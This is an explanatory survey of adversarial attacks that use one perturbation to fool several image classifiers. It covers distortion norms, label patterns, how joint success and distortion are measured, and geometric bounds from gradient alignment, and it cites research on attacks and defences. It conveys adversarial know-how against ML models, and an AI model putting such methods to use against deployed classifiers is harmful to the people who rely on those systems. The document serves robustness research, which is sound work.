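# The distortion cost of fooling several image classifiers with one adversarial perturbation

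## What it means to attack several classifiers with one perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Most research considers one classifier at a time and looks for the smallest change to the pixels that alters its output. The attack is harder when the same changed image goes to several classifiers and the attacker wants a particular output from each. The change then usually has to be larger, by an amount that depends on the classifiers, the outputs the attacker wants, and how the size of the change is measured.

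### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and computes a score for each label in a fixed list. A neural network usually turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest score because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

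Three image datasets recur in this field. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, with ten labels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, also with ten labels. ImageNet contains photographs with 1,000 labels, which many models process at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. An attacker can therefore adjust about 150,000 numbers per image on those models.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a typical neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a sum of the size of r and the network's loss on l (a number that falls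 as the network's output moves towards l). On AlexNet, an ImageNet model, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. They named the changed images adversarial examples.

A search like this needs the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. To compute it, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work from the model's outputs or from other models.

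Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running the targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. The smallest untargeted perturbation can therefore never be larger than the smallest targeted one. *Priority Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Multiple Deep Neural Networks* reports an average distortion of 3.95 for targeted attacks and 2.45 for untargeted attacks against several MNIST models at once.

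### The size of a perturbation

Take an image of only four pixels, with values 100, 150, 200 and 50 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker adds r = (3, 0, −4, 0) and gets 103, 150, 196 and 50. Three norms are in common use for the size of r:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: 4.

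The perturbation s = (2, 2, 2, 2) brightens the whole image slightly. Its L1 norm is 8, its L2 norm is 4 and its L∞ norm is 2, so it is larger than r under L1 but smaller under L2 and L∞. Anyone who claims to have found "the smallest perturbation" therefore has to state the norm, the pixel scale and whether the measure averages over pixels. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, rescales the pixels to a range of one and then divides the sum of the absolute changes by the number of values. On the original scale, that average would be 7/4 = 1.75 for r. Carlini and Wagner warn that none of these norms perfectly measures what people notice.

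### One perturbation, several constraints

Suppose there are m models. Write kᵢ(x) for the label that model i outputs on image x, and pᵢ for the label that the attacker demands from it. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to k₁(x + r) = p₁, k₂(x + r) = p₂, …, kₘ(x + r) = pₘ

*Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* (Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2020) states the problem in this form, using the L2 norm. With m = 1, only one constraint remains, and the problem is the same as the one from 2013 except for the condition that pixels stay in range. Each equation amounts to an inequality between scores, because model i outputs pᵢ when its score for pᵢ is at least as high as its highest score for any other label. The same r must therefore satisfy m inequalities, one for each model.

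The four-pixel image shows how this can affect the distortion needed. Consider two models that are simpler than real ones. Model A gives its demanded label once the first pixel rises by 3, and model B gives its own once the third pixel falls by 4. Attacking them separately takes distortions of 3 and 4 under any of the norms. Attacking them together takes r = (3, 0, −4, 0), which has a distortion of 7 under L1 and 5 under L2, but 4 under L∞, the same as attacking model B alone.

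The problem can also be viewed geometrically, as Perdomo and Singer (2019) do to design their attacks in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*. A set of n classifiers with k labels each divides the space of all images into up to kⁿ regions, each with its own list of labels, one from each model. That is up to 100 regions for two MNIST models and 10¹⁸ for six ImageNet models. Attacking the set means finding the region nearest to the original image whose list is acceptable to the attacker.

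Some of those regions may be empty. For example, two copies of the same network can never give one image two different labels, however large the perturbation. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) call the existence of a solution for every list of labels a very strong assumption, but the tests so far favour the attacker. Khan and colleagues found solutions for several lists on five MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Megyeri and colleagues succeeded in every attack they tried on sets of three to six ImageNet models. In one example, six models each give a perturbed photograph of a Gila monster a different wrong label: bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple.

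### What the attacker can demand

The list (p₁, …, pₘ) is the label pattern. Four kinds matter here, shown below for three models and a handwritten 3.

| Label pattern | What the attacker demands | Outputs that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | No model outputs the true label | 8, 5, 8 |
| One shared wrong label | All models output the same wrong label | 8, 8, 8 |
| A different wrong label for each model | Each model outputs its own assigned wrong label | 8, 5, 2 |
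| Some models fooled, others correct | Chosen models output a wrong label, the rest output the true one | 8, 8, 3 |

*Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon et al., 2018) illustrates the case of different labels with a single altered road sign that model A labels "stop" and model B labels "left turn", while a person would take it for a right turn.

A looser goal never needs a larger perturbation than a stricter one that falls inside it, because any perturbation that meets the stricter goal also meets the looser one. Three digit classifiers can produce 1,000 lists of outputs. Of these, 729 (9 × 9 × 9) contain no correct label, nine repeat one wrong label three times, and one is 8, 8, 8. The smallest perturbation that makes all three models wrong is therefore no larger than the smallest one that makes them agree on some wrong label, which is no larger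 than the smallest one that makes them agree on 8. The goals 8, 8, 8 and 8, 5, 2 can't be ranked this way, since neither contains the other. Whether different labels are harder to get than a shared one depends on the models and on which labels the attacker picks.

The same formula covers attacks that leave some models correct. Khan and colleagues let a demanded label be the true one, so that an attacker can fool "enemy" classifiers while leaving "friend" classifiers correct. If a friend classifier labels the original image correctly, its constraint holds before the attack starts. The difficulty is keeping it satisfied while r moves the other models away from the true label.

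### Problems with similar names

The terminology in this literature is loose, and papers with "multiple models" or "multi-target" in the title can be about quite different things.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, by a vote or an average. To fool an ensemble of three that votes, an attacker needs two members to agree on a wrong label. If the ensemble averages, fooling one member can be enough. Suppose only two labels are in play and the true label leads by 1 point in two models and trails by 3 points in the third. The average lead is then −1/3, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) argues that an ensemble can still decide correctly under attack because an attack rarely fools all its members at the same time. The joint problem requires the perturbation to fool every member. A perturbation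 that gets the same wrong label from every model also fools their vote and their average, but one that fools the vote or the average may leave some models correct.

A perturbation transfers when it fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. Szegedy and colleagues observed this on MNIST. They trained two networks of the same architecture on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them, with an average distortion of 0.062. The other network misclassified only 5.9% of the attacked images. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Extra distortion can therefore help a perturbation fool a second model even when the attacker targets only one.

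Transfer attacks are easily confused with attacks on several classifiers because many of them also use several known models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked groups of ImageNet models because perturbations made against one model almost never made another predict the target label. Their goal was to fool a model outside the group, such as the commercial service Clarifai.com. An attacker with that goal may accept more distortion. Liu and colleagues could fool a known model with a root-mean-square change below 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, but those images transferred poorly, so their transfer tests used changes of about 23. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes transferable targeted attacks as ones that reliably get a specific wrong label from multiple models, which could also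 describe the shared-label pattern. Transfer attacks and shared-label attacks differ in whether the attacker has the internals of all the models that must fail.

"Multi-target" can also describe a generator that handles many target labels. *Once a MAN*, by Han, Dong and colleagues, trains a single network that takes an image and a target label and outputs an adversarial image for that label. Earlier generators each handled one target label, so covering every label of an ImageNet model required training 1,000 of them. Each image the new generator produces still has to satisfy only one constraint on one attacked model.

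A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model when added to almost any image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found such changes for ImageNet models. On two of the six networks tested, a single perturbation that moved no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255 changed the labels of over 90% of validation images. This kind of attack must fool one model on many images, whereas the joint problem is to fool several models on one image. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) goes further by assigning each image its own target label, still on one model. A universal perturbation can also fool other models. One made for the network VGG-19 changed the labels of more than half the images on each of the other five networks, but this is another case of transfer.

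### Who faces the problem

The simplest case is an attacker whose image will reach products from several manufacturers. Megyeri and colleagues imagine one of the manufacturers hiring the attacker, who might then want the products to make different mistakes. Such an attacker needs white-box access to every product, which is a strong assumption. Perdomo and Singer defend it by arguing that a defender should prepare for the worst case and that many practitioners deploy pre-trained models that anyone can download. The second argument is weak for closed commercial models. For those models, the distortions measured in white-box experiments are what an attacker could achieve with more information than a real one would have.

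One possible defence sends each image to several models and raises an alarm when their labels differ. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to make every model give the same wrong label and accept the distortion this requires.

Perdomo and Singer study another defence, which picks a model at random for each image. They treat it as a game in which the defender chooses a model and the attacker chooses a perturbation within a budget. If some perturbation within the budget fools every model, the random choice doesn't help the defender. If none does, every perturbation leaves at least one of the n models correct, so a defender who picks uniformly is right with a probability of at least 1/n. The defence therefore stops working once the budget is large enough for a single perturbation to fool all the models. Below that budget, the attacker does best to randomise as well. When no allowed perturbation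 fools both of two models, any fixed perturbation fails on at least one of them, but an attacker who chooses between two perturbations with equal probability can fool either model half the time.

A more recent concern is that models built from the same data and training methods share their weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) fix the budget and count how many different attacked versions of an image it takes to break a given share of a pool of models. If one perturbation fools the whole pool, the count is one. After they further trained 20 varied MNIST classifiers on labels from a single teacher model, breaking 85% of the pool took substantially fewer attacks, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. The counts are upper bounds, since a better search might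 need fewer attacks. Even so, the experiment suggests that testing models one at a time can miss an increase in how easily they can be attacked as a group.

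## How distortion and joint success are measured

Researchers have two ways to measure how much harder an attack becomes when it must fool an additional model. They can run a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation on each image, and report its distortion. Or they can fix a budget ε and report the share of images on which an attack succeeds with a perturbation no larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack usually doesn't try to shrink a perturbation that already works, so the size of its perturbations is a poor estimate of the minimum needed.

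### From distortions to a curve

Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs on five images, first against model A alone and then against A and B with one shared perturbation. It finds these (invented) distortions:

| Image | A alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

With a budget of 3, an attacker can fool A on three images and both models on two, so a fixed-budget experiment would give success rates of 60% and 40%. Raising joint success to 60% takes a budget of 4, so at that success rate adding B requires 1 more unit of distortion, an increase of a third. It requires 3 more units at 80% (7 instead of 4) and 5 more at 100%. Anyone who reports the extra distortion for adding B therefore has to give the success rate too.

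Repeating this for every budget produces a curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness-perturbation curve of a single model as

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

where d(x) is the distortion that the attack needed on image x. The definition extends to a set of models if d(x) is the distortion of one perturbation that meets the demand on all of them. The joint success rate at budget ε is then 1 − ρ(ε), and the cost of another model is the horizontal gap between two curves at the same height. The vertical gap is the success lost at a fixed budget, which can mislead. In the example it is 20 percentage points at a budget of 3, 40 points at 5, and zero at 10, where both attacks always succeed.

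One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve because it finds a separate distortion for each image, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again at each budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Model rankings changed with the budget, and under the L2 norm 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Curves for two sets of models, or for two label patterns, could cross in the same way, and a test at one budget would not show this.

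The horizontal gap is the difference between the table's two columns after each is sorted from smallest to largest, so the 60% marks on the two curves may correspond to different images. If both attacks were run on the same images, researchers can also subtract image by image, which here gives increases of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, an average of 2.2.

### When the attack misses the smallest perturbation

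The true smallest distortion is never larger than the one an attack finds, but it may be much smaller. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack. DeepFool's average distortion was 0.91 on an ImageNet model, compared with 0.32 for their attack. The figures were 0.85 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 2.11 and 1.36 on MNIST. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference in distortion, which was fivefold on CIFAR-10.

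Scionis and colleagues reduce this error by running several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keeping the smallest perturbation found. They measure effort in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model, and build the combination step by step, each time choosing the addition that improves the result most per query. On one ImageNet model with an L2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified, while a combination with 12,000 queries left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore missed a successful perturbation within the budget on about 5% of images. The combination used more computation than AutoAttack, but a version with only 4,000 queries left 16.8%.

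That model showed the largest improvement of the 13 held out for testing. The improvement averaged 1.5 points under L2, but under L∞ the researchers' combination did slightly worse than AutoAttack. Even a large pool of attacks gives only an estimate.

These tests used single models, but the problem is worse for sets of models, because the extra distortion needed to fool another model is measured as the difference between two overestimates. Suppose the true smallest distortions are 2.0 for one model and 2.4 for two, and an attack finds 2.1 and 3.0. The measured increase is 0.9, but the true increase is 0.4. An attack may well overshoot more on a larger set, since it has to satisfy more constraints at once, and that would make the measured increase too large.

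Researchers can use the joint attack to partly check whether an attack on one classifier found the smallest distortion. A perturbation that fools both A and B also fools A, so if the joint attack finds a smaller distortion than the attack on A alone, the attack on A missed the minimum. Researchers can then use the smaller value for A as well.

### Pixel scales and image sizes

Changing each of an image's n input values by t gives an L2 distortion of t√n, so L2 distortion grows with image size even when the change to each value stays the same. Dividing by √n removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change, which Liu and colleagues used in their transfer tests.

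The same L2 distortion means a larger change per input in a smaller image. The root-mean-square change per input is the L2 distortion divided by the square root of the number of inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distortion of 2.28 on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, is about 0.006 per input, or 1.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs, it is about 0.081 per input, or 21 steps.

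The conversion can change which of two distortions is larger. The L2 figures below are the average distortions that Carlini and Wagner report for their attack with randomly chosen target labels. The other columns are calculated from these figures.

| Dataset | Inputs per image | L2 distortion | Change per input, 0 to 1 scale | Change per input, 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 0.063 | 16 |
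| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

Fooling the ImageNet model required almost three times as much L2 distortion as fooling the CIFAR-10 model, but about a third as much per input dimension.

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attack that relies on fractional changes to those values may fail after rounding. Carlini and Wagner round every pixel before they count a success, and if rounding has undone the attack, they adjust pixels one at a time.

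Distortions are safer to compare as ratios than as differences, because a ratio such as "a third more distortion" means the same on any pixel scale and at any image size. Ratios still depend on the norm, as the four-pixel image in the previous section showed.

### Joint, average and worst-model success

When one perturbation faces several models, there are three reasonable ways to report how often it succeeds:

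- Joint success is the share of images on which the perturbation meets the demand on every model.
- Average success is the mean of the models' separate success rates.
- Worst-model success is the lowest of those separate rates.

Joint success can't exceed worst-model success, which can't exceed average success, and the gaps can be large. If an attack fools four models on every image and a fifth on half of them, average success is 90%, but joint and worst-model success are both 50%.

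The models' individual success rates do not determine joint success, even when the rates are identical. Suppose an attack fools each of five models on 90 of 100 images. If it fails on the same ten images for every model, joint success is 90%. If it fails on a different ten for each model, with no overlap, it fools all five on only 50 images, and joint success is 50%. If the failures are independent, joint success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In general, for m models that each have a success rate of s, joint success can range from max(0, 1 − m(1 − s)) to s. For ten models at 90%, the range is 0% to 90%.

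Joint success may be higher than the independent figure, because some images seem to be easy to attack on many models at once, which would make failures overlap. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, made perturbations on each of seven ImageNet models and tested them on the other six, which gives 42 pairs of models. Averaged over three attacks, 1,743 of their 19,025 images produced transfers in more than 25 pairs, and 585 did so in fewer than five. However, an attack on several models could lower joint success if it sacrifices a different model for each image to make progress on the rest.

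The lower limit of 50% applies only if all five success rates come from the same perturbations. If researchers attack each model separately, they get five perturbations per image, and perhaps none of them fools all five models. Joint success at that budget could then be zero even if each separate attack succeeds on 90% of images.

The measure that matters depends on the defence. If the defence picks a model at random, the attacker's chance of success is the average success rate. If the attacker knows that a single model will judge every image but not which one, they are guaranteed only the worst-model success rate. If the defence raises an alarm when the models disagree, the attacker needs joint success on a shared wrong label. Joint success also corresponds to the constrained problem in the previous section and is needed to judge the min-max attacks covered later.

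### Which images enter the average

In the five-image example, the average distortion is 3 for A alone and 5.2 for A and B together. If the joint attack is limited to a distortion of 5, it succeeds only on the first three images, with distortions of 2, 3 and 4, which also average 3. Adding B then appears to require no extra distortion, because the average excludes the two hardest images.

Some published averages cover only successful attacks, as Carlini and Wagner state theirs do. Their MNIST table lists an average L∞ distortion of 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in one step, but with random target labels that average covers only the 42% of attempts that succeeded. Their own attack averaged 0.16 with a 100% success rate. They print the success rate beside each average so that readers can see how many attempts it leaves out, and an average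 quoted without that rate is close to useless.

One remedy is to compare medians, counting every failure as larger than any success. In the example, the median is 3 for A and 4 for both models, an increase of 1 unit, which matches the curve at 60%. This works as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. Another remedy is to use only images on which both attacks succeeded. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, add paired comparisons of this type to make sure that a change in the set of successful images does not explain their results. In the example, pairing also gives an increase of 1 unit. The comparison is fair but covers only the easier images, and the average increase over all five is 2.2.

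Selecting images before the attack introduces a different bias. An attacker who accepts any wrong label needs no perturbation to fool a model that already mislabels the image, so researchers tend to keep only the images that every model classifies correctly. With seven models, Ozbulak and colleagues kept 19,025 images, about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. Adding models can only shrink the sample, as it does in the test sets of Megyeri and colleagues.

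The images that remain are unlikely to be typical. Ozbulak and colleagues found that images needed less distortion when the model's second-highest probability was close to its highest. The ratio of those probabilities correlated with L2 distortion at between −0.54 and −0.64, depending on the attack. When many models all get an image right, they probably classify it with more confidence, so it probably takes more distortion to attack. If so, measured distortion would rise as models are added even if the extra constraints required no more distortion. This bias makes the distortion added by extra models look larger, whereas averaging over successes tends to make it look smaller.

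Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting images once, with the largest set of models, and using the same images for every smaller set. The result then holds only for images that all the models classify correctly, but differences in the images no longer affect the comparison between sets of models.

Using the same images also removes a good deal of noise. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images from their 19,025, and the highest and lowest average L2 distortions differed by as much as 1.01. Those are the extremes of many draws, so two ordinary samples would differ by less. Still, a small difference between two papers that sampled their own images may come from the choice of images rather than the models.

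### Distortion and visibility

Attackers usually want perturbations too small for people to notice, but norms are an imperfect guide to what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that rotating or shifting a photograph slightly is almost invisible but changes many pixel values by a lot, and that removing a few important edges can change what people see with little effect on the norm.

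Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, looked for better measures of distortion than norms. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, and asked 18 people to rate the 360 results from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". A measure called Most Apparent Distortion had a correlation of 0.977 with the ratings. For SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, the correlation was 0.936. The researchers argue that norms are unsuitable because they ignore where the changed pixels lie and treat every change as equally important.

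Correlations this high are easier to get when the images range from untouched-looking to badly damaged. Predicting when a change first becomes noticeable is harder, and that point matters more to an attacker. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested this directly in a behavioural experiment and found that neither the pixel norms nor SSIM matched people's judgements of just-noticeable differences. The 3-norm (the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes) came closest but still left a lot of variation unexplained. LPIPS, which compares a trained neural network's responses to the original and altered images, did better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), where it correlated well with how often people could spot an attack.

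For a single attack method, a smaller budget makes the perturbation harder to see. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered face photographs side by side and did no better than chance at an L∞ budget of 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people viewed a mix of clean images and images altered to attack vision-language models. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

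Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also compares four attacks at a budget of 16. Participants marked as altered 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These percentages only rank the attacks by visibility. Participants had to choose 20 of 40 images as altered when all 40 were, so the average had to be 50% however visible the changes were.

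A joint attack may arrange its changes differently from an attack on one model, so a 30% increase in L2 distortion doesn't show that the image looks 30% worse. Shirian and colleagues show how much the arrangement can vary. They limited how far an L1 attack on an ImageNet model could change any single input value, then compared the results with unrestricted perturbations of nearly the same L1 size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median largest change was 0.016 with the limit and 0.457 without it. Limited perturbations also had lower LPIPS distances in separate comparisons, though the researchers do not claim that people would fail to see them.

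## Why each added model can raise the smallest perturbation, and by how much

Suppose an attacker has demands for models A and B, then adds a demand for model C. Any perturbation that meets all three demands also meets the first two, so the perturbations that work for three models are a subset of those that work for two. The smallest perturbation in the subset can't be smaller than the smallest in the full set, so adding C either raises the minimum distortion or leaves it unchanged. This holds under any norm and for any kind of classifier. If no perturbation meets all three demands, the attack fails however much distortion is allowed.

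A model's boundary distance is the smallest distortion that makes that model output its target label, ignoring the other models. A joint perturbation must do this for every model in the set, so its distortion is at least the largest of their boundary distances.

The proof holds only if the earlier demands stay in place. If the attacker goes from the pattern 8, 5 on two models to 8, 8, 8 on three, the demand on B changes from 5 to 8, and the new pattern may take less distortion. Demands also change when an attacker with a fixed pool of five models fools four and protects one instead of fooling three and protecting two. This can produce falling curves like those of Khan and colleagues.

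Majority voting is another exception. If a defender adds two models to a three-model vote and both already mislabel the image, the attacker has to fool only one of the original three instead of two.

Measured distortions can also fall when an attack misses the minimum. Such a miss is hard to rule out. Perdomo and Singer show that a version of the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

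### The cost for linear models

The proof doesn't say how much distortion a model adds. For that, it helps to assume that scores change in proportion to the perturbation, an approximation that Megyeri and colleagues use at each step of their attack. For model i, let gᵢ be the lead of the strongest rival label over the demanded label. Let vᵢ be the gradient of the demanded label's score minus the rival's. The perturbation r then succeeds on model i when vᵢ · r ≥ gᵢ. Dividing both sides by the length of vᵢ gives

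wᵢ · r ≥ dᵢ

where wᵢ is a vector of length 1 and dᵢ = gᵢ/‖vᵢ‖. The shortest r that satisfies this one constraint is dᵢwᵢ, which has length dᵢ, so dᵢ is the boundary distance. The product wᵢ · wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which models i and j are most easily pushed to their demanded labels. This cosine is their gradient alignment. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

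Now take n models with the same boundary distance d and the same alignment ρ between every pair. Let u be the average of the n directions. Averaging the n constraints gives u · r ≥ d, and since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, ‖r‖ ≥ d/‖u‖. Multiplying out u · u gives n terms equal to 1 and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρ, all divided by n²:

‖u‖² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Hence

‖r‖ ≥ d·√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

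The perturbation r = d·u/‖u‖² has exactly this length. It satisfies every constraint, because wᵢ · u equals ‖u‖² for each model. The bound is therefore the smallest joint L2 distortion, which the table gives as a multiple of d.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
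| No limit on the number | no ceiling | 3.16 | 1.41 |

With perpendicular directions, distortion grows as √n, where n is the number of models. The second model adds 41% and the twentieth adds only 2.6%, but the total never levels off. A budget of ε can cover at most (ε/d)² models, where d is the distance to each model's boundary, so a budget of 3d covers nine. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves the same geometric fact, that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with one fixed vector. The paper uses it to count the perpendicular perturbations that fool one model, whereas here the fixed vector is the perturbation and the perpendicular directions belong to the models.

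Even a small positive alignment ρ keeps the smallest perturbation from growing beyond d/√ρ, however many models are added. Equally aligned directions can each be treated as the sum of a part shared by all the models and a part of its own. Each direction has a cosine of √ρ with the shared part, so a step of d/√ρ along the shared part reaches every boundary. With 20 models, an alignment of 0.1 reduces the required distortion by 41% compared with perpendicular directions.

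Negative alignment makes the attack harder than the perpendicular case. Fooling two models takes a perturbation of size 2d at ρ = −0.5 and 4.5d at ρ = −0.9. At ρ = −1/(n − 1), the directions cancel, so u is zero and the averaged constraint becomes 0 ≥ d, which no perturbation can satisfy. This happens with two models when their directions are opposite, and with three when their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. With 20 models, an alignment of −0.053 between every pair is enough.

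Real models are not linear, so the linear constraints may have no solution even when the original problem has one, as Megyeri and colleagues point out. Their attack therefore takes a limited step and recomputes the gradients at the new image.

### Models that add no distortion

Models usually have different boundary distances, in which case adding a model may not raise the smallest perturbation. Suppose model A has a boundary distance of 1, model B has a boundary distance of 0.3, and their alignment is 0.5. The shortest perturbation that fools A has length 1 and moves the image 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 along B's direction. Fooling B requires only 0.3, so the same perturbation fools both models. B's constraint is not binding, because removing it would not reduce the smallest distortion.

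For two linear models, B is free whenever ρ·d_A ≥ d_B. If neither model is free, the smallest joint distortion is

√((d_A² + d_B² − 2ρ·d_A·d_B)/(1 − ρ²))

With distances of 1 and 0.3, the smallest perturbation that fools both models has size 1.04 at ρ = 0 and 1.36 at ρ = −0.5. Adding a fragile model to a set that contains a robust one increases this size only a little, unless the fragile model's direction opposes the robust model's.

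How much a model raises the distortion also depends on the order in which researchers add models. With ρ = 0.5, adding B to A leaves the distortion at 1, but adding A to B raises it from 0.3 to 1.

For any number of linear models whose alignments are all zero or positive, the joint L2 distortion lies between the largest boundary distance and √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²), where dᵢ is the boundary distance of model i. It equals the lower bound when the smallest perturbation for the model with the largest distance also fools all the others, and the upper bound when the models are perpendicular. In real networks, adding model B to model A adds no distortion when the smallest perturbation for A also transfers to B and produces the label required of B.

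### How the norm changes the cost

For linear models, alignment and boundary distance determine the size of the smallest perturbation under the L2 norm, but not under other norms. Two examples with two pixels each both have an alignment of zero, but their smallest perturbations differ in size under another norm.

In the first example, each model depends on a separate pixel, as in the four-pixel example earlier. Each gives its target label once its own pixel rises by 1, so the smallest joint perturbation is (1, 1). In the second example, both models depend on both pixels. Fooling model A requires the sum of the two changes to be at least 2, and fooling model B requires the first change minus the second to be at least 2. Adding the two constraints shows that the first pixel must rise by at least 2, so the smallest joint perturbation is (2, 0) under all three norms.

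| Distortion for one model → for both | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models read separate pixels | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1.41 | 1 → 1 |
| Models read the same pixels | 2 → 2 | 1.41 → 2 | 1 → 2 |

Fooling a second model raises the L2 distortion by a factor of √2, whether the two models read separate pixels or share two pixels and disagree about which way to move one of them. The L∞ distortion doesn't rise when the pixels are separate, because it measures only the largest change to any pixel, but it doubles when the pixels are shared. The L1 distortion doubles when the pixels are separate and doesn't rise when they are shared. Networks generally read the whole image, so the separate-pixel case is unlikely to describe them well. If two models' gradients had many independent, normally distributed values, the L∞ distortion would also rise by a factor of about √2.

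Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset in which two models learned to rely on different pixels. They took MNIST images of 3s and 7s and gave two central pixels opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel is informative without the other. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and their product identifies the digit perfectly. On the original images, L2 perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two kinds of model at a rate above 60%. On the modified images, flipping the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model and a standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, but neither perturbation transferred. The attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

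### Why a shared wrong label has a ceiling

Let x be a handwritten 3 and z a real picture of an 8 that every model recognises. Adding the perturbation z − x to x gives z, so every model outputs 8. The smallest perturbation that makes every model output 8 is therefore at most the distance from x to z. Adding models doesn't change this limit, provided that each new model also recognises z. The same limit applies if the perturbation only has to make every model wrong.

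This upper limit is high, since replacing one picture with another wouldn't count as an adversarial perturbation. But a smaller change in the same direction can be enough to fool the models. Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST digits in a straight line towards the nearest test image of a different digit. A logistic regression model stopped giving the true label after an L2 distance of about 4 on average, and the decision boundaries of a support vector machine and a neural network were less than 1 away from its boundary along the same line.

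A perturbation can fool several kinds of model without using any model's gradient. In a test of telling 3s from 7s, shifting each image by a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The correct digits remained obvious to a human viewer. The linear model's direction had a cosine of 0.55 with the difference between the averages. If several linear models all had this cosine and the same boundary distance d, a shift of d/0.55, or about 1.8d, along that difference would fool all of them.

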